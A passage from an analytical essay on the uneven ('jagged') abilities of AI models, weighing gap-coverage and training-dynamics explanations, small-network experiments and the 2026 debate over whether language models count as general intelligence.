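The error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them. In a gap of length 2, the error in the middle is $1\times1/2 = 0.5$. In a gap of length 8, it is $4\times4/8 = 2$. Averaged over a whole gap of length $X$, the error is $X/6$.

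Gans compares the AI's knowledge to a bridge whose planks sag between its supports. Suppose the spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long spans. Weighted by distance walked, the average span is $0.2\times2 + 0.8\times8 = 6.8$ metres. In the same way, a user with a random task is more likely to land in a large gap than in a small one, so a count of gaps makes the AI look more reliable than users find it.

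Doubling the number of supports cuts the spans to 1 and 4 metres. The average error halves, from 1.13 to 0.57, and so does the error at the worst point, from 2 to 1. But the longer spans still make up 80% of the distance walked, and the error at the worst point is still 1.8 times the average.

In the full model, the known points lie at random, with an average of $\lambda$ per unit of distance. The average gap is then $1/\lambda$, a randomly chosen task falls in a gap of average length $2/\lambda$, and the average error is

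$$\frac{1}{6}\times\frac{2}{\lambda} = \frac{1}{3\lambda}$$

The table shows what happens as the points get denser. The percentages follow from Gans's formula for the gap around a random task.

| Known points per unit | Average error | Tasks in gaps over 4 times the average gap | Tasks in gaps over 4 units long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| 2 | 0.167 | 9.2% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 0.083 | 9.2% | under 0.001% |

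The third column supports Gans's main conclusion, that denser coverage makes an AI better without making it more even. About one task in eleven falls in an unusually large gap, however dense the coverage. The last column is more encouraging, because if a user can tolerate errors up to a fixed size, the gaps too large for that user soon almost disappear as coverage gets denser.

The basic model therefore helps explain why a system can answer one question and fail a very similar one, but it doesn't explain well why some failures persist for years. Those require coverage to be thin in particular places, a possibility Gans mentions as an extension. Suppose one region has 10 known points per unit and another has 0.5. The average errors are 0.033 and 0.667, a ratio of 20. If developers double the coverage of the first region and ignore the second, the ratio rises to 40, so the AI becomes more uneven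 even as it improves.

Tencent's extra translation training likewise helped mainly the languages it added. Developers who keep adding mathematics practice problems may be improving mainly their models' mathematics.

The model also doesn't explain why an AI's gaps differ from the gaps in people's knowledge. To explain why a machine that proves theorems can't load a washing machine, we have to add that the machine's known points come mostly from text, while people get theirs from years of handling things.

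### Other causes of uneven depth

Uneven training can produce uneven ability even when the data has no gaps. Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, argue that training adjusts a network's weights mostly for the skills that reduce the loss fastest. If keeping a long story consistent hardly affects the loss, the network will barely learn to do it, however many long stories are in the data.

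In Shu and Wei's theory, a training run can make only a limited amount of adjustment to a network, so using more of it on one skill leaves less for others, unless the skills have something in common. That exception matters because Huan and colleagues found transfer from mathematics to other reasoning. Shu and Wei predict that measuring where the adjustments go early in training would show which skills will be weak at the end. They haven't tested this, and the result would depend on how researchers divide a network's behaviour into skills.

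In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) trained small networks on a game in which the right answer is always known. The network sees a series of boards and has to predict the probabilities for the next one. Each board has four blocks of various sizes in five slots, and only the total size of the blocks in the first slot matters. A total of 24 or more turns a hidden switch on, 12 or less turns it off, and anything in between leaves it unchanged. When the switch is on, the next board has a one-half probability of a high total. When the switch is off, the next board has the same probability of a low total.

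On ordinary sequences the average error was tiny. Tsiokos then tried sequences in which one decisive board came first and up to eight neutral ones followed, so the network had to remember the switch's position. On the worst of these, the network's prediction was about as wrong as if it had the switch in the opposite position. In another check, of all 24,435 possible boards, three networks misread 58, 328 and 87, and most of the mistakes involved totals within 1 of a cutoff.

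Gaps in coverage can explain some of this, because long neutral sequences and totals near the cutoffs are uncommon. But adding more boards at the cutoffs to the training data didn't reliably cure the misreadings, and networks that trained on long neutral sequences still failed on some. Other experiments changed the network or its training and kept the data the same:

- **Connection.** Three networks learned to calculate the totals as a separate output, but their predictions didn't use it. They misread 331, 725 and 637 boards. When Tsiokos fed the calculated totals into the prediction, the numbers fell to 117, 43 and 39.
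- **Format.** Networks that received the exact totals, with a separate input for each possible value, misread 0, 0 and 2 boards. Networks that received the same totals as ordinary numbers misread 317, 121 and 10.
- **Forgetting.** Three networks began with a perfect ability to add up the blocks. After a single training step on the prediction task, they got only 393, 5 and 518 of 1,555 sums right.

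A network can have the knowledge a task requires and still fail, because the knowledge doesn't reach the part of the network that needs it, arrives in a form that part can't easily use, or is lost in later training. This is hard to fit into Gans's model, where an AI always makes the best possible use of what it knows.

The networks had only about 40,000 weights and played a single game, and Tsiokos ran each condition three times. Of 42 sequences that later networks got wrong, 19 have no clear explanation. These results don't establish that a model millions of times larger fails for the same reasons.

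Large models show some similar signs, however. In the box-searching test, GPT-5's score on the hard picture version rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when Haznitrama and colleagues added text describing what the picture already showed. GPT-5 could search, and the picture contained everything it needed, but it couldn't reliably use that information in its search. Too little training on pictures could have caused this, as Gans's model would suggest, or the network could have extracted the information and failed to use it. Researchers could test this by checking whether the network's internal activity encodes the positions of the tokens. If it does even when the model makes a mistake, training on more pictures alone may not help.

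## Whether uneven depth undermines the vindication

AI models can now prove open conjectures but can't load a washing machine. Everyone in the debate accepts that such gaps exist, but some think the classical theorists still deserve credit for predicting general AI, while others think the gaps show that the models aren't general at all. Yudkowsky said in 2011 that an early general AI might be better at some things than at others, so a gap refutes the theorists only if it counts against a particular claim they made.

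### People have gaps too

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a comment in the journal *Nature*, argues that large language models already have general intelligence. Its argument about gaps has four steps:

1. Individual people have general intelligence.
2. No individual can do every cognitive task, and even experts make mistakes in their own fields.
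3. So a system can have general intelligence without being able to do everything or always being right.
4. Language models perform well across many domains, so they have general intelligence despite their gaps.

Johnson, who wrote about the comment for the University of California, describes three levels of evidence for the last step. The lowest is ordinary conversation. In one test, people who chatted by text with GPT-4.5 judged it human 73% of the time. The next includes olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans achieve. Chen and colleagues think the models have reached the first two.

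The third step is hard to deny, because a definition of general intelligence that excludes every human would be useless. The fourth is weaker, because people's gaps differ from the models'. A surgeon who can't play the violin could take lessons. Chen and colleagues answer the objection that models need far more data than children to learn something by saying that a chess master who took ten years to become one plays as well as one who took a single year. The two do play equally well, but the faster learner is more intelligent under Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. The *Nature* argument therefore supports the breadth claim but gives little support to the new-task claim.

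Philosophers raised other objections in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. Daniel Story noticed that Chen and colleagues start from a definition based on what humans can do, but later dismiss the demand for physical skills as bias in favour of humans, pointing out that the physicist Stephen Hawking was no less intelligent for being unable to move. Whether physical skills are required affects which gaps count. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine covered only intellectual activities, so a machine that couldn't do the laundry could still meet it. But Yudkowsky wrote about learning many different jobs, and plenty of jobs involve handling things.

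Tim Maudlin objected that good answers don't prove intelligence, however many domains they cover. A table with an answer for every possible question would also give good answers, but only the people who wrote it would be intelligent. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the *Nature* argument to functionalism, which defines mental states by what they do instead of what they are made of.

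The breadth claim concerns what a system can do, so it doesn't depend on this dispute. Maudlin's table matters more to the source claim, because the table's breadth would come entirely from stored content. But language models aren't tables. GPT-3 solved most three-digit sums, although hardly any of them appeared in its training text.

Vannacci (2026) makes a related argument in *AI and the human mind*, a reply published in *Nature*. We don't fully understand how human minds work, but we know developers built language models to predict tokens. Vannacci thinks this mechanism explains the models' behaviour without any need to assume intelligence, and that evidence of general intelligence would have to be behaviour that the mechanism can't fully explain.

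No computer program could meet that standard, because its mechanism accounts for everything it does. We also can't tell what a network has learned from its training method. Raventós and colleagues used the same method to train some networks that relied on memorised tasks and others that could solve new ones.

### Taking "general" literally

The novelist and programmer Robin Sloan relies on the ordinary meaning of the word. Sloan (2026), in *AGI is here (and I feel fine)*, argues roughly as follows:

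1. The key word in "artificial general intelligence" is "general", which means not limited to a single purpose.
2. Earlier systems such as AlphaGo and AlphaFold did what their makers trained them to do and nothing else.
3. Language models can do a huge variety of things, although their makers trained them for one purpose.
4. So language models are general, even though many tasks still defeat them.

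Sloan thinks AI became general with GPT-3 in 2020, and writes that GPT-3 beat specialised models on a wide range of language tasks. That overstates the result, since GPT-3 scored below the best specialised systems on most tests. But Sloan's argument requires only that GPT-3 was useful at many tasks. Some minimum depth is still necessary, because otherwise a program that answered every question badly would count as general.

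Sloan also distinguishes the models' "immediate generality" from the "eventual generality" of a diligent person. A model can attempt thousands of tasks straight away, while a person starts with far fewer but can learn almost any of them with enough time. The breadth claim predicted immediate generality. Eventual generality is closer to the new-task claim, and Sloan accepted in January 2026 that models fell short of it. Sloan cited Chollet's puzzles, which are now a much less convincing example of something models can't do.

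Critics who deny that the models are general may be raising the standard as AI improves. Sloan imagines showing the models of 2026 to GPT-3's creators just after they published their paper, and is sure they would have called the models AGI. *AGI is Here*, a forum post from the same year, uses the standard its author would have set in 2018, which included reasoning, planning and achieving goals. These thought experiments are weak evidence, because both writers know what happened and are reconstructing what someone would have said beforehand.

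Other writers think the standard has become easier. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that Legg, Hutter and Goertzel's definitions required flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that people who cite test scores have replaced this with a weaker standard. They have better evidence than Sloan, because those definitions were in print by 2014. A system that could do only what its training covered would not meet them, however many subjects the training included.

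Quattrociocchi and colleagues are less convincing about what models can do. They dismissed the early AI solutions to Erdős's problems as mostly rapid recombination of known techniques, sometimes on obscure questions. The later unit distance proof also used known tools, but it solved a prominent problem.

They give a better example of how test scores can mislead. When language models and people rated the reliability of news sources, they often reached the same verdicts but used different criteria. Where the evidence was thin or conflicting, people often withheld judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently. A test that scores only the verdicts would not reveal this weakness.

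### Gaps that close quickly

Many gaps haven't lasted, which suggests another defence of the theorists:

1. If models lacked a general ability to learn, each weak area would stay weak until engineers built something new for it.
2. Many weak areas have improved greatly within months, including work with medical records, robot control and unfamiliar games.
3. So today's gaps are poor evidence that the models lack a general ability.

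The first premise is wrong as stated, because developers can also close a gap by adding data or practice for that task. Hanson would have expected a system with many separate skills to improve wherever someone added a missing skill. Tencent raised its translator's scores in 64 languages mainly by training it on those languages, so the fast improvement is weak evidence of general ability.

We would learn more from a gap that closed without anyone working on it. GPT-5.6 Luna came close when it got much better at spotting misaligned medical scans after only two examples. Most improvements are harder to interpret because companies don't publish what they trained their models on.

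We also hear most about the gaps that researchers measure. A public test gives developers a reason to fix a weakness and a way to show that they have. Weaknesses without a test may last much longer unnoticed. Progress on well-known tests therefore makes gaps in general seem to close faster than they do.

### When one skill doesn't predict another

In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives a reason to doubt that a model's successes mean what a person's would:

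1. In people, skill at one kind of task often predicts skill at similar tasks.
2. In language models it often doesn't, since they can solve hard problems and fail at similar ones that seem easier.
3. So success on a test tells us less about a model's wider abilities than the same success would tell us about a person's.

One of Mitchell's examples comes from a study by Apple researchers, who added irrelevant remarks to simple arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because small kiwis still count. A solver misled by the remark might subtract five and answer 185. All the models the researchers tested did substantially worse when such remarks were added.

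This doesn't necessarily conflict with the common factor, which is based only on comparisons between models, whereas Mitchell is comparing a single model's performance on different tasks. If every model gets worse when a problem mentions small kiwis, their ranking may stay the same.

The best reply to Mitchell is that a network trained on text may acquire skills in a different order from people and still have abilities that apply to many tasks. A teacher can assume that a student who solves equations can also add, because nearly everyone learns addition first. That assumption may not hold for a network. Mitchell's argument is therefore a good reason not to judge models by human exams, but it doesn't show that they have no general ability.

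The kiwi example is harder to explain this way, because the models already had the arithmetic they needed. It counts against Yudkowsky's reason for the bundling claim, which is that a mind's skills all draw on the same parts. The Apple study tested older models, and newer ones make fewer such mistakes. But GPT-5 showed a similar weakness when it searched boxes perfectly working from text but much less well working from pictures.

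Mitchell also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in late 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". If this is still true, it counts against a strong version of the new-task claim, in which a general AI learns unfamiliar work as easily as a person does. But it wouldn't make the models narrow systems, because a model can generalise much worse than a person and still much better than Deep Blue, which couldn't apply any of its chess ability to draughts.

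ARC-AGI-3 is the best evidence against Sutskever's view, because GPT-6 Astra learned its games in fewer actions than people needed. We can't tell how much of this ability came from practice on similar games.

### Whether anything is general

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, rejects the idea of general intelligence altogether. LeCun's argument, with a last step that applies it to the theorists, is:

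1. Any real system has limited time and memory, so it can do well at only a tiny fraction of all possible tasks.
2. Evolution adapted people to tasks that mattered for survival. They seem general to themselves because they don't notice what they can't do.
3. So neither people nor machines are general.
4. Therefore the theorists can't have been right to predict general AI, because there is no such thing.

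The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* describes a public argument about this in December 2025. LeCun gave the example of chess, which he said people are terrible at because they can't remember enough possible lines of play. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent, but said that a general system could in principle learn anything a computer can calculate, given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains come close to this. He was more impressed that people had invented chess than that they play it imperfectly.

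LeCun and three colleagues replied in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) that what a brain could learn with unlimited resources is irrelevant, because no brain has them. They also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no learning method is best for every problem.

For example, suppose a program has seen a thousand 0s and has to predict whether the next symbol is 0 or 1. If every possible sequence is equally likely, half of those that start this way continue with 0 and half with 1, so every prediction method is right half the time. A method can do better only if some sequences are more likely than others, so it has to suit the world in which it is used.

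This doesn't refute Legg and Hutter, because their measure gives more weight to environments that shorter programs can describe, and a program that prints 0 forever is shorter than one that switches to 1 after exactly a thousand symbols. A learner biased towards simple patterns can therefore do well on it. The limit on resources is a more serious objection, since even Hutter's ideal agent would need unlimited computing power.

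Much of this dispute is about words. LeCun and Hassabis agree that people can learn a great many things, that they can't do everything, and that computers beat them at chess. Hassabis calls human intelligence general, while LeCun calls it specialised. If the theorists had written "one system that can learn to do most of what people do", step 4 would fail without any change in the facts. But Legg and Hutter defined intelligence over all environments that a computer could simulate, so LeCun's objection to that ideal is substantive.

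Goldfeder and colleagues also make a factual claim that bears directly on the breadth claim. They argue that a system with a fixed amount of effort will do worse at each task as it takes on more, so developers should use one AI to fold proteins and a different one to fold laundry. If 100 units of effort are split evenly across 1,000 unrelated tasks, each gets a tenth of a unit. But a system can apply what it learns from one task to related ones. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge this, and warn that tasks can also interfere.

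Which effect is larger depends on the task. AlphaFold supports Goldfeder and colleagues' view, because no general model has matched it, while translation counts against it, because general models have overtaken most systems built only to translate. They could reply that some large models are specialised internally, because they send different inputs through different parts of the network. But the breadth claim was about what one system can do, and it didn't require every part to work on every task.

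They accept that general learning methods tend to beat methods that rely on expert knowledge, but they still think a system benefits from concentrating on one domain. Stockfish's network, for example, learned to score positions from data but can only play chess. Someone could therefore agree with Yudkowsky that learning methods matter more than handwritten knowledge and still reject the breadth claim.

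### Breadth that follows the training data

The last argument against the theorists uses the pattern of the gaps as evidence about their cause:

1. The source claim says that breadth comes from a general learning method more than from accumulated content.
2. Models tend to be strong where they have plenty of text or practice and weak where they have little.
3. If the learning method were the main source of breadth, their ability in each domain would depend less on the amount of training material.
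4. So the pattern of strengths and weaknesses counts against the source claim.

One reply is that every learner needs material. A brilliant linguist who had never seen Kazakh couldn't translate it, but that wouldn't show that linguistic talent doesn't matter. Yudkowsky expected his AI to read the Internet, so he didn't think a machine could know things without learning them. Developers also use the same training rule for Kazakh, chemistry and verse.

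The reply shows that a general method is necessary, but the source claim is that the method matters more than content. The third premise also doesn't specify how much less an ability should depend on training material. Translation results suggest that this dependence varies with model size, since small models did much worse in languages with less text and the largest did only slightly worse. This is as much evidence for the importance of computing power as for the importance of a good learning method.

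This argument is more damaging than the complaint that models are bad at some things. It weakens the credit for predicting breadth, because a forecaster deserves less credit when a result comes about for a different reason than the one they expected. It doesn't refute the breadth claim itself, since one system can cover many domains wherever its abilities come from. The argument counts more against Yudkowsky than against Good or Bostrom, who claimed much less about where breadth would come from.

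### "Jagged AGI"

Ethan Mollick takes a middle position. In November 2026 he defined AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. This definition excludes physical work and most whole jobs. Even by this limited standard, he judged Claude Fable 5.2 to be "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI", because it was still well below human level at parts of many tasks.

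Mollick's tests show both sides of this verdict. He asked Fable to turn a small USB keyboard into a game console, and as far as he could tell, there were no public instructions for doing this. The model read the code of the two programs that controlled the keyboard, worked out how to use its lights, knob and joystick, and wrote six games. This supports the new-task claim only modestly because, although the keyboard was unfamiliar, the model had probably had a lot of practice reading and writing code.

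He also told Fable to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sellers about local park and water projects before the bidding opened. It then read public agendas from 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had produced this by the end of a semester. But he stopped before the launch, partly because he worried that the business would charge customers for a poor service, so the test showed only that Fable could plan a business.

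The word "almost" is slightly misleading because it suggests that little remains to be done. A system that is nearly good enough at everything may still finish few projects without help.

"Jagged AGI" also covers very different kinds of gap. Willison (2025) quotes Mollick's earlier use of the term for o3 and Gemini 2.5, which were so unreliable that people often needed expertise to find out where they worked. By November 2026 Mollick thought the problem was no longer simple errors, and his examples were mostly about taste and judgement. The label fairly describes both generations, but users can't predict from it what will go wrong. Mollick expects the jagged phase to pass, and he wonders "a bit anxiously" how long it will last.

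### The claims that AGI has arrived

The argument became more public in September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived (Revell, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the release the start of "the AGI era" and said he personally thought "we're there".

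Both men had a commercial interest in saying so. According to Revell, OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, and 400,000 more were on the way. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* noted that this was Huang's second such announcement that year. Their commercial interest is a reason to check the claim, but it doesn't make the claim false.

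The AGI Society tried to check this by comparing Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed over the years. It found no generally accepted test for AGI, and some of the proposed ones had not been tried on Astra. For Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass as a person in conversation, the society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models. The proposed tests also included a list of ten very different tasks from Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who would count success at eight or more as strong evidence of generality. Marcus cited this list in his response to Huang.

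The society also warned against crediting one system with another's achievements. According to OpenAI, its proposed proof for the fluid problem came from a more capable internal model, and Astra only helped to formalise and check it. The breadth claim predicted that a single system would work across many domains. If a company uses one model to prove theorems, another to read scans and a third to control robots, no single model has that breadth, and the result would be closer to Drexler's forecast of separate services.

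People who disagree about whether AGI has arrived often mean different things by the term. The table compares six standards. Hassabis's standard is a definition that Goldfeder and colleagues quote. His verdict, that AI systems were "nowhere near" AGI, is from January 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

| Who | What counts as general intelligence | Do current models have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sloan | Doing many kinds of task, not just one | Yes, since GPT-3 |
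| Chen and colleagues | Breadth and depth comparable to an individual person's | Yes |
| Mollick | Matching most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer | Almost |
| Hassabis | Doing nearly any cognitive task that people can do | No |
| Quattrociocchi and colleagues | Flexible, reliable competence in unfamiliar situations | No |
| Goldfeder and colleagues | Being able to do any task at all | No, and neither do people |

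Sloan and Hassabis could agree about every test result and still give opposite answers, because Sloan's standard is much lower. Their disagreement is therefore not evidence about whether the theorists were right. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post replying to the *Nature* comment, describes human-level intelligence as a "grab bag of abilities" and concludes that AI has it in one sense but not in another. That is a sensible answer to a question about what a word means, but the four claims are more specific, and some of them can turn out false.

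Other disagreements would remain even if everyone stopped using the word "general". According to The Decoder, LeCun argues that intelligence shows in solving new problems without prior training, not in accumulated knowledge or skills, and that current language models therefore lack it. Chen and colleagues think the models' record across many domains is enough. This is partly another dispute about definitions, but LeCun's view also implies that models will do badly at work unlike anything in their training. If a model learned such work as quickly as a person, without special preparation by its developers, LeCun would be wrong about what these systems can do, and the new-task claim would have much better support.
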